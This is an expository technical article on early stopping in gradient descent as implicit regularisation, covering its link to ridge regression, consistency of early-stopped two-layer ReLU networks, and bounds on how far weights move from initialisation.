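# Early stopping as implicit regularisation for gradient descent on neural networks, and how its guarantees fail when stopping and training parameters grow without coordination

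## What is early stopping, and what would it mean for an early-stopped network to be consistent?

Early stopping means ending training before the error on the training data reaches its minimum. The training method is usually gradient descent, which changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. When the data contain noise, the early steps mostly pick up patterns that also hold for new cases, while later steps increasingly fit the noise in the particular sample. A model from partway through training can therefore predict better than one trained to the end. Regularisation is anything that limits how complex a fitted model can become. Most methods do this by adding a penalty term to the quantity that training minimises. Early stopping does it without such a term, so it is called implicit regularisation. In linear regression, its effect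 closely resembles that of the penalty used in ridge regression.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace the idea to applied mathematics, where Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, studied an iteration that recovers an unknown function from indirect measurements. These problems are often ill-posed, meaning a small error in the measurements can cause a large error in the answer, and stopping the iteration early limits that amplification. For neural networks, the usual reference is Morgan and Bourlard's 1989 experiment on 64 noisy points from 16 classes, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*. At the lower of two noise levels, their largest network's accuracy on the training points rose from 47.2% to 91.1% between 5,000 and 10,000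 passes through the data, while its accuracy on a second set with fresh noise fell from 40.5% to 28.1%.

### Risk and label noise

A training sample consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where each $x_i$ is a list of measurements and each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The theory assumes that the pairs are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A model $f$ assigns each input a real-valued score, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The empirical risk $\widehat{R}(f)$ is the average loss over the training sample, and the population risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a new pair from the same distribution. The goal is a low population risk, but training acts on the empirical risk.

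Labels are noisy when the same input can carry different labels on different occasions. In an extreme case, the label is $+1$ with probability 0.8 and $-1$ with probability 0.2, whatever the input. The best possible rule always predicts $+1$ and errs on 20% of new cases, and more data cannot lower that rate. The lowest population risk that any function can reach is called the Bayes risk, which is 20% here. A model's excess risk is its population risk minus the Bayes risk, so a rule that errs on 32% of new cases has an excess risk of 12 percentage points.

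Counting errors gives gradient descent little to work with, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no prediction at all. Classifiers therefore train on a smooth substitute, very often the logistic loss

$$\ell(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z}),\qquad z=y\,f(x).$$

The loss is close to zero when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude, and it grows almost in proportion to the magnitude when the sign is wrong. It also lets scores be read as probabilities, since the sigmoid function $\phi(r)=1/(1+e^{-r})$ maps a score $r$ to the modelled probability that the label is $+1$.

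For the coin, a constant score $r$ has population risk $0.8\ln(1+e^{-r})+0.2\ln(1+e^{r})$. This risk is smallest at $r=\ln 4\approx 1.39$, where the sigmoid equals 0.8, and its value there, the Bayes risk, is about 0.50. A constant score of 5 has the same sign and so the same 20% error rate, but its sigmoid is 0.993 and its logistic risk is about 1.01, about twice the minimum, because the loss on each $-1$ label is about 5.

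### Gradient descent and where it ends

Write $W$ for all the parameters that training can change. Gradient descent repeats the update

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-\eta\,\nabla\widehat{R}(W_i),$$

where the gradient $\nabla\widehat{R}$ is the direction in which the empirical risk rises most steeply. The multiplier $\eta$ is the step size, the number of updates $t$ is the iteration budget, and their product $\eta t$ is the training time.

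Suppose ten draws of the coin label give $+1$ nine times, and the model is a single constant score $r$ that starts at 0. The gradient is then $\phi(r)-0.9$. With a step size of 1, the modelled probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after one update, 0.75 after four and 0.80 after six, then continues towards 0.9, the share of $+1$ labels in the sample. Twelve updates at half the step size give the same training time and reach 0.79. Stopping at a training time of six gives almost the true probability, while training to convergence overshoots it.

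That result was partly luck. If the sample had contained seven $+1$ labels, gradient descent would have ended at 0.7, and stopping sooner would only have left it further from 0.8. Also, no one could have worked out the stopping time of six from the ten labels alone, because it depends on unknown properties of the data distribution. A stopping time with this dependence is called an oracle stopping time.

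A model with many parameters can be flexible enough to interpolate, meaning it fits every training label exactly, including the noisy ones. For a classifier, this means the sign of the score matches the label at every training point. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in linear models. The two classes overlap in the population, so no rule classifies every new case correctly. But if the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, some linear rule will almost surely separate the training sample perfectly.

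Gradient descent does not stop there, because the logistic loss is positive at every finite score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. On noisy data, this includes becoming more confident in labels that were flukes. The stage in which the empirical risk keeps falling while the population risk rises is called overfitting.

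Interpolation increases the error in the coin example. The simplest interpolating rule copies the label of the nearest training point. A copied label is $-1$ a fifth of the time, independently of the new label, so the rule errs with probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$.

### A network with two layers

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, work with nearly the smallest neural network that raises the difficulties of larger ones:

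$$f(x;W)=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max\{0,\;w_j^{\top}x\}.$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units, where $m$ is the network's width, is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It takes a weighted sum of the input, with its own weight vector $w_j$, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each unit's output by a sign $a_j$ and adds the results. Before training, each sign is set to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the entries of the weight vectors are drawn from a standard Gaussian. Gradient descent then changes only $W$, the matrix whose rows are the $w_j$, and leaves the signs fixed. With enough units, and a constant appended to the input, these networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. However, the empirical risk is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of $W$, so the standard guarantees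 for gradient descent on convex functions do not directly apply.

The temperature $\rho$ scales the network's output. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ keeps the size of the untrained network's scores independent of its width. For an input of length 1, their standard deviation is $\rho/\sqrt2$. With $\rho=1$, scores one standard deviation either side of zero correspond to modelled probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67, which come from the random initial weights and not from the data. Where the true probability is close to one half, these initial scores are an error that interferes with learning. Ji and colleagues suppress them by making $\rho$ small, a method they call brute force. With $\rho=0.1$, the two probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52.

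### Calibration

Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match frequencies. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated. A 110-layer image classifier was on average much more confident than it was accurate, while a five-layer design from 1998 was well calibrated on the same images. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated, but that miscalibration is still common after many passes over the same data and after fine-tuning.

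The theory of early stopping uses a stricter sense of calibration, in which the modelled probability must be correct for each input. Suppose the true probability $p(x)$ of the label $+1$ is 0.9 for half of all inputs and 0.7 for the other half. A model that assigns 0.8 to every input is calibrated in the everyday sense, since 80% of the labels are $+1$, but not in the strict sense, since it is off by 0.1 on every input. The calibration error is the average squared gap, $\mathbb{E}\,[(\phi(f(x))-p(x))^2]$, which is 0.01 in this example.

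Strict calibration comes for free with a low logistic risk. Ji and colleagues use the chain

$$\text{excess risk}\;\ge\;2\times\text{calibration error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(\text{excess classification error})^2,$$

in which the last quantity compares error rates. If the excess logistic risk goes to zero, the modelled probabilities approach the true ones and the error rate approaches the lowest possible. The reverse does not hold. A constant score of 5 on the coin has no excess classification error at all and an excess risk of about 0.5. Something similar happens in practice: in one of the training runs of Guo and colleagues, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch in which the test loss was getting worse. Whether stopping late does harm can thus depend on whether the user needs labels or probabilities.

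### Consistency

A training method is consistent if its excess risk goes to zero as the sample size grows, for every data distribution in a stated class. Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*, starts with the class of all distributions and then allows narrower classes, such as those where the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input. Ji and colleagues prove that early-stopped networks are consistent, assuming only that the inputs are bounded. Wu and colleagues define consistency by classification error alone, which is a weaker requirement.

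Consistency is a property of the procedure that sets how to train a network at each sample size, not of any single network. A network trained on 10,000 examples has one fixed excess risk, but the definition concerns a sequence of trained networks, one for each sample size.

The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, an older method with only one setting to choose, illustrates the point. It predicts the majority label among the $k$ training points closest to the input. On the coin labels it errs 32% of the time with $k=1$ and 26% of the time with $k=3$, at every sample size, because a vote among three noisy labels stays just as noisy when the neighbours move closer. With any other fixed $k$, the error also stays above 20%. Cesa-Bianchi explains that the remedy is to let $k$ grow without limit as $n$ grows, but more slowly than $n$. Consistency is therefore a property of the schedule $k(n)$, and "nearest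 neighbours is consistent" has no definite meaning until a schedule is specified.

An early-stopped network needs a width, temperature, step size and iteration budget for every sample size $n$, plus a limit on how far the weights may move from their random start if the stopping rule includes one. If training time stays constant while $n$ grows, the network can remain too close to its starting point to fit the true probabilities. It can also end up interpolating the training data if the iteration budget goes to infinity while $n$ stays fixed. Ji and colleagues write every setting as a power of $n$, up to constant factors, with the width growing as the 40/3 power of the number of updates. Their theorem may not cover a method that changes one of these rates and leaves the others alone.

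Consistency also does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. Cesa-Bianchi states a theorem that, for any learning method and any sequence of sufficiently small numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk on which the method's expected error stays above that sequence at every sample size. Smoothness assumptions give a rate, typically $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for inputs with $d$ features. At that rate, getting within 0.1 of the Bayes risk with ten features takes on the order of $10^{11}$ examples. An inconsistent method can be the better choice on a small sample.

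## Why does stopping gradient descent early limit complexity?

Gradient descent fits some patterns in the data much faster than others, and an early stop leaves the slow ones mostly unfitted. Linear regression shows this most clearly, because there one can solve the algorithm exactly. The model predicts $x^\top w$ for an input $x$, the labels may be any real numbers, and the empirical risk is half the average squared error:

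$$\widehat R(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i^\top w)^2 .$$

Gradient descent starts from $w=0$.

### The spectral filter

Gradient descent learns at different speeds in different directions, depending on how much the inputs vary along each one. Let $\widehat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. The eigenvectors of $\widehat\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it. If the inputs are people's heights and arm spans, measured from their averages, most of the variation lies along overall size, which has a large eigenvalue. The difference between height and arm span varies little, so its eigenvalue is small.

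Write $c$ for the component of $w$ along one eigenvector, and $\hat c$ for the value of that component that minimises the empirical risk. The slope of the empirical risk in this direction is $\lambda(c-\hat c)$, so one update gives

$$c_{s+1}=c_s+\eta\lambda(\hat c-c_s).$$

Each update closes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining gap, whatever happens in the other directions. After $t$ updates from zero, with $\eta\lambda<1$,

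$$c_t=\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\right]\hat c .$$

The bracket is the fraction of the least-squares fit that gradient descent has completed in each direction. The formula is called a spectral filter because this fraction is larger for directions with larger eigenvalues.

Ridge regression minimises $\widehat R(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\mu$ is the penalty, and fits the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ in each direction. The table compares it with 20 updates of gradient descent at a step size of 0.5.

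| Eigenvalue | Fraction fitted by gradient descent | Fraction fitted by ridge, penalty 0.1 | Ridge penalty that would give gradient descent's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.095 |

Statisticians often measure the complexity of such a fit by adding up the fractions, and call the sum the effective number of parameters. For gradient descent here, the sum is 1.74, although the model has three parameters. A thousand more directions with eigenvalue 0.0001 would add only about 1. A model can therefore have far more parameters than examples and still be simple when training stops.

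The penalty of 0.1 in the table comes from matching the two filters in the weak directions. When $\eta\lambda$ is small, $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ is close to $e^{-\eta t\lambda}$. If $\eta t\lambda$ is small as well, gradient descent fits a fraction of about $\eta t\lambda$, while ridge fits about $\lambda/\mu$. The two agree when

$$\mu=\frac{1}{\eta t},$$

which is $1/(0.5\times20)=0.1$. In very strong directions both methods fit nearly everything, so the penalty hardly matters there. They differ most in between: at $\lambda=\mu$, ridge fits half and gradient descent about 63%.

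Stopping gradient descent early is equivalent to ridge regression with a separate penalty for each direction, though no single penalty reproduces it exactly. Ali and colleagues prove that every iterate solves a penalised least-squares problem in which the penalty along a direction is $\lambda/((1-\eta\lambda)^{-t}-1)$. This penalty is very small along strong directions, as the last column of the table shows. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the equivalence to step sizes that change during training, replacing $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ with the product of the factors $1-\eta_s\lambda$.

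### Noise and the best stopping time

Holding back the weak directions helps because noise affects them most. Suppose each label equals $x^\top w^*$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In each direction, the least-squares value $\hat c$ then equals the true component $c^*$ plus an error with variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. If gradient descent has fitted a fraction $g$, and new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, that direction adds on average

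$$\underbrace{\lambda (c^*)^2(1-g)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{g^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{variance}}$$

to the excess risk, measured in squared error. The bias is the part of the true pattern that training has not yet picked up. The variance is the noise it has picked up. As $g$ rises with training, the first term falls and the second grows.

If every true component in the three directions above equals 1, the noise variance is 4 and there are 100 examples, the excess risk changes as follows.

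| Updates | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1100 | 0 | 1.1100 |
| 5 | 0.0704 | 0.0396 | 0.1100 |
| 25 | 0.0155 | 0.0614 | 0.0769 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0857 | 0.0894 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1200 | 0.1200 |

The best stopping time is 25 updates. Training longer does harm mainly in the weakest direction, where a complete fit removes a bias of 0.01 but adds a variance of 0.04. Sonthalia and colleagues also find that bias falls and variance rises during training for a wide range of step-size schedules, as long as the steps are small enough.

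More data lowers the variance, so it is better to train longer. With 400 examples instead of 100, the best stopping time in this example rises to about 135 updates and the excess risk falls to 0.025.

How the best stopping time grows generally depends on the target function. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derive a stopping rule for kernel regression, which replaces each input with a possibly infinite list of features and stays linear in the weights. They compare two runs of gradient descent from the same start, one on the training sample and one on the whole population. The population run approaches the target function, and its remaining distance from that function is the bias. The sample run drifts away from the population run, and the gap between them is the variance, which early stopping keeps small.

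Their rule uses an index $r$, which is larger when the true function depends more on the strong directions. With a constant step size, training should stop after about $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ updates. A larger $r$ means stopping earlier, because gradient descent fits the strong directions quickly. For $r=1$, the rule gives $n^{1/4}$ updates, or 10 for 10,000 examples, so doubling the number of updates requires 16 times the data. If the step size instead shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt s$ at update $s$, the rule for $r=1$ gives $n^{1/2}$ updates, or 100 for the same data. The training time (the sum of the step sizes) grows at the same rate in both cases. The rule is an oracle stopping time, because $r$ depends on the unknown distribution.

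Yao and colleagues describe their error rates as suboptimal. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, later proved that early-stopped gradient descent is minimax-optimal for several classes of kernels, including those that describe functions with a given number of derivatives. Minimax-optimal means that no method has a better rate on the hardest problem in the class. A later section covers their stopping rule, which can be computed from the training data.

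### Early stopping against ridge regression

Similar filters need not give similar risks, but Ali and colleagues prove that the total risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and $t$ now stands for training time. Set $\mu=1/t$ and $u=t\lambda$. Gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-u}$ of a direction unfitted, and ridge leaves $1/(1+u)$, which is never smaller, so the bias of gradient flow is never larger than that of ridge. The fraction that gradient flow does fit, $1-e^{-u}$, is at most 1.2985 times ridge's $u/(1+u)$. The variance depends on the square of this fraction, so it is at most $1.2985^2\approx1.69$ times as large, and the bound on total risk follows.

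This bound holds for any true weights when the risk is the error in the weights or in predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues needed to average over random true weights with the same expected square in every direction. Under that assumption, they also showed that the lowest risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times the lowest risk of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two lowest risks differed by only 0.4%.

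An isotropic signal favours ridge, and the bias-variance formula shows why. The fraction that minimises a direction's contribution to the excess risk is

$$g=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2/(n(c^*)^2)} .$$

If $(c^*)^2$ is the same in every direction, this is exactly the ridge filter with penalty $\sigma^2/(n(c^*)^2)$. Gradient descent's filter has a different shape, so it cannot match the ridge filter at several eigenvalues at once. In the three-direction example, ridge with the ideal penalty of 0.04 has an excess risk of 0.0750, while gradient descent stopped at the best time has 0.0769.

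Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, prove that with an isotropic signal, optimally tuned ridge has a strictly lower prediction risk at new inputs than gradient descent at any stopping time, apart from degenerate cases such as inputs with only one distinct nonzero eigenvalue. They also show that when gradient descent is run on the ridge objective with a penalty at least as large as the ideal one, the risk falls with every update, so early stopping has no benefit. Variance still grows during training, but the bias falls faster. Sonthalia and colleagues independently obtained a similar result for general step-size schedules.

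Stark and Steinberger conclude that early stopping cannot be nearly statistically efficient. That seems too strong, because Ali and colleagues' bound limits the loss to 22% under the same assumption about the signal. The practical case for the penalty rests as much on convenience as on efficiency, because with the right penalty nobody has to decide when to stop.

The ranking changes if the signal lies in the strong directions. Suppose the true components in the three-direction example are 1, 0 and 0. Gradient descent does best with four updates, which give an excess risk of 0.0405. The best ridge penalty is about 0.105, and its excess risk is 0.0516, which is 28% higher. Ridge needs a fairly large penalty to limit noise in the two empty directions, but the same penalty also shrinks the one nonzero component. Four updates of gradient descent correspond to penalties of 0.07, 0.44 and 0.49 in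 the three directions, so they shrink the signal less and the noise in the empty directions more. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail when the true weights lie along the leading eigenvector.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, show how far this advantage extends. They prove that for every ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge. The theorem holds with high probability over the training inputs and does not require an isotropic signal. It does assume that

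- the true relation is linear, with noise of mean zero and bounded variance
- the inputs, once rescaled to equal variance in every direction, have independent components without heavy tails
- the signal is not arbitrarily strong compared with the noise.

The constant depends on the last two conditions and can exceed 1.69. The stopping time is usually $t=1/(\eta\mu)$, the standard match with ridge. When the penalty is so small that ridge predicts poorly, the proof takes $t=0$ instead.

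Ridge has no such guarantee relative to gradient descent. It can be worse by a factor that grows with the sample size, because of a weakness called saturation. In a strong direction, ridge leaves a fraction of about $\mu/\lambda$ unfitted, while the fraction that gradient descent leaves unfitted shrinks exponentially with training time. If the target depends mostly on strong directions, ridge can remove the resulting bias only with a penalty so small that it fits noise in other directions.

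Wu and colleagues (2026) derive rates for the case where the $i$-th eigenvalue falls as $i^{-a}$ and the target has the smoothness index $r$ from above. Gradient descent with a training time of $n^{a/(1+2ar)}$ reaches an excess risk of order $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$, which is minimax-optimal for every $r$. Ridge matches this rate up to $r=1$ and then stops improving. For $a=2$ and $r=2$, the rates are $n^{-8/9}$ for gradient descent and, on the hardest problems, no better than $n^{-4/5}$ for ridge. The ratio between these powers grows slowly with $n$, reaching about 3.4 at a million examples, before constants.

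The results of 2025 and 2026 are compatible. Stark and Steinberger call one method better if its risk is lower by any amount, and they assume that the signal is isotropic. Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors and allow the signal to be stronger in some directions. With an isotropic signal, the two methods' risks shrink at the same rate, but ridge's is lower by a constant factor. Ali and colleagues explain why either method can be better. If the noise and the true weights are Gaussian, gradient flow at any given stopping time is the best possible estimator for one particular distribution of the weights, in which strong directions tend to have larger components. Ridge is the best possible estimator when all directions have components of similar size. Which method predicts better depends on which of these distributions better describes the true weights, and this is seldom known in advance.

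Neither method is best for all linear problems. Wu and colleagues also consider one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one example at a time, using each once. They construct a problem with one fairly strong direction and a very large number of weak ones. On this problem, the excess risk of ordinary gradient descent is at least of order $n^{-0.2}$ at any stopping time, while the one-pass method reaches order $(\log n)/n$. When the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large gaps, ordinary gradient descent is again never worse than the one-pass method by more than a constant factor.

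### Other convex losses

The filter formula relies on squared loss. For logistic loss, the curvature of the empirical risk changes with the scores. The second derivative of the loss is 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.05 at a score of 3, so gradient descent no longer learns each direction at a fixed speed. A weaker argument still applies if the empirical risk is convex and smooth, where smooth means that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved.

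Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, build a general method on this argument. Let $z$ be any fixed weight vector. Expanding the square shows how one update changes the squared distance to $z$:

$$\|w_s-z\|^2-\|w_{s+1}-z\|^2=2\eta\,\nabla\widehat R(w_s)^\top(w_s-z)-\eta^2\|\nabla\widehat R(w_s)\|^2 .$$

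A convex function lies above its tangents, so $\nabla\widehat R(w_s)^\top(w_s-z)$ is at least $\widehat R(w_s)-\widehat R(z)$. Smoothness, with a step size of at most $1/L$, guarantees that the update lowers the empirical risk by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\widehat R(w_s)\|^2$. Together these facts imply that the left-hand side is at least $2\eta(\widehat R(w_{s+1})-\widehat R(z))$. Adding up all $t$ updates cancels the intermediate distances. Since the empirical risk never rises, the result for a start at zero is

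$$\widehat R(w_t)-\widehat R(z)\;\le\;\frac{\|z\|^2-\|w_t-z\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

This is the basic inequality for gradient descent, which appeared in various forms in earlier work and which Paik and colleagues extend to several related algorithms. It implies that the empirical risk of $w_t$ exceeds that of $z$ by at most $\|z\|^2/(2\eta t)$, which is 0.045 for a vector of length 3 and a training time $\eta t$ of 100. It also limits the length of $w_t$. While the empirical risk of $w_t$ is at least that of $z$, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so $w_t$ is no further from $z$ than zero is, and its length is at most $2\|z\|$. If some short vector predicts well, gradient descent must therefore come close to that vector's empirical risk before its own weights can grow long.

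The inequality also relates gradient descent to explicit regularisation when the loss is not squared error. In their 2025 paper on logistic regression, Wu and colleagues use it to compare $w_t$ with the minimiser of $\widehat R(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ at $\mu=1/(\eta t)$. For every convex and smooth empirical risk and every stopping time, the length of $w_t$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the penalised solution, and the angle between them is at most $\pi/4$.

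These limits are wide. In the three-direction example, if all least-squares components equal 1, the ratio of lengths after 20 updates is 1.14 and the angle is about 4 degrees. Wu and colleagues explain that the theorem cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because the two methods can end at different points when the empirical risk has many minimisers. The theorem concerns weights and does not by itself imply that the predictions have similar risks.

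Paik and colleagues bound the risk of early-stopped gradient descent for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression, with fixed inputs in $d$ dimensions. Its excess risk over the best weight vector of length at most $b$ is at most of order $b\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound for ridge regularisation has the same order, and neither bound requires the model to be correct. Sharper analyses reach rates close to $d/n$ in some of these models, so the matching bounds do not establish that the two methods perform equally well.

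### What changes in a neural network

All of these results use fixed features, and the basic inequality also needs a convex empirical risk. A neural network usually has neither. In the two-layer network of the previous section, hidden unit $j$ passes on an input only when $w_j^\top x$ is positive. As the weights move, units switch on for some inputs and off for others. The matrix that would take the place of $\widehat\Sigma$ changes during training, along with its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so there is no formula for the fraction fitted after $t$ updates.

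The change can be large when training adjusts both layers. Suppose a network with one input predicts $uvx$, and gradient flow trains both $u$ and $v$. The gap between $uv$ and its least-squares value then shrinks at a relative rate proportional to $u^2+v^2$. If both weights start at 0.1 and the product has to reach 1, this factor rises from 0.02 to 2, a hundredfold increase. In linear regression, the relative rate for each direction is constant. The same training time can therefore give very different amounts of regularisation, depending on the initial weights.

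The proof of the basic inequality uses convexity, so it fails on a non-convex surface. There, a weight vector $z$ can have much lower empirical risk than the current weights even though the downhill direction does not lead towards it. Gradient descent may then move away from $z$, and the argument no longer limits the norm of the weights.

If every hidden weight starts at zero, every hidden unit outputs zero, and under the usual convention for the derivative of a ReLU at zero, the gradient is zero too. Gradient descent then can't move the weights, so networks start from random weights. The analogue of ridge regression would therefore penalise distance from those initial weights rather than distance from zero.

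Linear theory still applies approximately in the regime known as lazy training, where a network's weights follow nearly the same path as those of its linearisation, the first-order expansion around the initial weights. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that this happens under some conditions, such as when the initial weights have a large variance. The linearised network is a kernel regression whose features are the network's gradients at the start, and its kernel is the neural tangent kernel. The spectral filter therefore describes the early-stopped network to a good approximation, as long as the weights stay close enough to their initial values.

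## Why do the proofs measure how far the weights have moved from their initial values?

A proof that applies linear theory to a neural network has to bound how far the weights move from their random initial values. Early stopping provides such a bound because gradient descent can move the weights only a limited distance in a given training time. The proofs measure the distance from initialisation as $\|W_t-W_0\|$, the Euclidean length of the change in the weights when they are all written as one vector.

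### Training time limits distance

Suppose the empirical risk is smooth and the step size is at most $1/L$, as in the previous section. Each update then lowers the risk by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\widehat R(W_s)\|^2$. Adding up $t$ updates gives

$$\sum_{s<t}\|\nabla\widehat R(W_s)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\eta}\left(\widehat R(W_0)-\widehat R(W_t)\right).$$

Update $s$ moves the weights by $\eta\|\nabla\widehat R(W_s)\|$, and the total distance is at most the sum of these moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of $t$ numbers is at most $\sqrt t$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

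$$\|W_t-W_0\|\;\le\;\eta\sum_{s<t}\|\nabla\widehat R(W_s)\|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\eta t\left(\widehat R(W_0)-\widehat R(W_t)\right)}.$$

This derivation requires only that large steps come from steep gradients and that steps along steep gradients lower the risk by a large amount. It does not use convexity. In the coin example with nine $+1$ labels out of ten, six updates move the score from 0 to 1.38 and lower the empirical risk from 0.69 to 0.36. The inequality allows a distance of up to 1.99.

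The logistic risk cannot fall below zero, and it starts near $\ln 2\approx0.69$ if the initial scores are small. After a training time of 100, the weights are therefore at most 11.8 from their initial values, whatever the data. Doubling that distance takes at least four times the training time. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) uses a bound of this order for two-layer networks with smooth hidden units, such as sigmoids.

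With ReLU units, the empirical risk is not smooth, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In the network of Ji and colleagues, the gradient has length at most $\rho$ for inputs of length at most 1, but this alone bounds the distance by $\eta\rho t$, which grows in proportion to $t$ instead of $\sqrt t$. Their proof obtains the $\sqrt t$ growth by a different argument, described below.

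### Distance from the start or size of the weights?

The size of the weights, which ridge regression penalises, is a poor measure of complexity for a network that starts from random weights. In the network of Ji and colleagues, $W$ has $md$ standard Gaussian entries, so its norm is about $\sqrt{md}$. With 10,000 hidden units and 100 input features, the norm is about 1,000 before training. Four times as many hidden units would double the norm, but the untrained network's scores would stay the same size.

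The movement needed to fit a pattern does not have to grow in this way. Ji and colleagues compare the trained network with a reference model of infinite width, which assigns to every possible initial weight vector $v$ another vector $\overline U(v)$ of length at most $R$. To imitate this model with $m$ units, they shift each weight vector from $w_j$ to

$$w_j+\frac{a_j\,\overline U(w_j)}{\rho\sqrt m}.$$

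Each unit's weight vector shifts by at most $R/(\rho\sqrt m)$, so the shifts of all $m$ units, stacked into one vector, have length at most $R/\rho$ at any width. For $R=5$, $\rho=1$ and 10,000 units, a weight vector of length about 10 shifts by at most 0.05.

Such small shifts can change the prediction because their effects on the score add up, while the units' initial outputs enter the score with random signs and largely cancel. The factor $a_j$ in each unit's shift matches that unit's sign in the second layer, so each unit can change the score by up to $R/m$ in the intended direction, and all of them together by up to $R$.

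The limit $R/\rho$ grows if the temperature $\rho$ falls as the network widens. For noisy data, Ji and colleagues set $\rho=m^{-1/8}$. Widening the network from $10^4$ to $10^8$ units then raises the limit by a factor of 3.2 and the norm of the weights by a factor of 100.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, found the same contrast in experiments with four-hidden-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. As the width increased, the distance from initialisation mostly stayed constant or fell, though it rose slightly at some very large widths. The distance from zero grows with the square root of the width. They also point out that an untrained network has not fitted anything, so its risks on the sample and on new data differ only by chance. Measures based on the norms of its weight matrices nevertheless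 grow with width, so by these measures a wide untrained network is very complex.

### Few hidden units switch on or off

When the weights stay close to their initial values, the network stays close to its linearisation. Linearising a ReLU network means treating each hidden unit as active on the same inputs as at initialisation, even after its weights have changed. The score is then linear in $W$, and only units that have since switched on or off can make it differ from the network's actual score.

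To count those units, Ji and colleagues consider an input $x$ of length 1, weights within distance $B$ of their initial values, and a threshold $r$. A unit can switch only if its initial sum $w_j^\top x$ was within $r$ of zero or its weights have moved by at least $r$. The initial sums are standard Gaussian, so at most about $rm$ units started that close to zero. The squared movements add up to at most $B^2$, so at most $B^2/r^2$ units have moved that far. Setting $r=B^{2/3}m^{-1/3}$ makes the two counts equal, so at most about $2B^{2/3}m^{2/3}$ units switch.

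A switched unit also causes only a limited error. Its sum has crossed zero, so the sum is no larger than the distance its weights have moved. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the movements of $k$ units add up to at most $\sqrt k\,B$. The error in the score is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt m}\cdot\sqrt{2B^{2/3}m^{2/3}}\cdot B=\sqrt2\,\rho\,\frac{B^{4/3}}{m^{1/6}} .$$

The published bound has the same powers, with a larger constant and a logarithmic factor.

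At this rate, the error shrinks slowly as width grows. If the distance doubles, the network needs $2^8=256$ times as many units for the same guarantee. With $\rho=1$, $B=5$ and a million units, the formula allows 58,000 switched units and a score error of 1.2, enough to move a modelled probability from 0.50 to 0.77. Reducing the allowed error to 0.12 takes $10^{12}$ units.

Much of this error comes from the worst case, in which the movement is concentrated in the units closest to switching. If each of the million units moved by 0.005, at most about 4,000 could switch and the score error would be at most 0.02.

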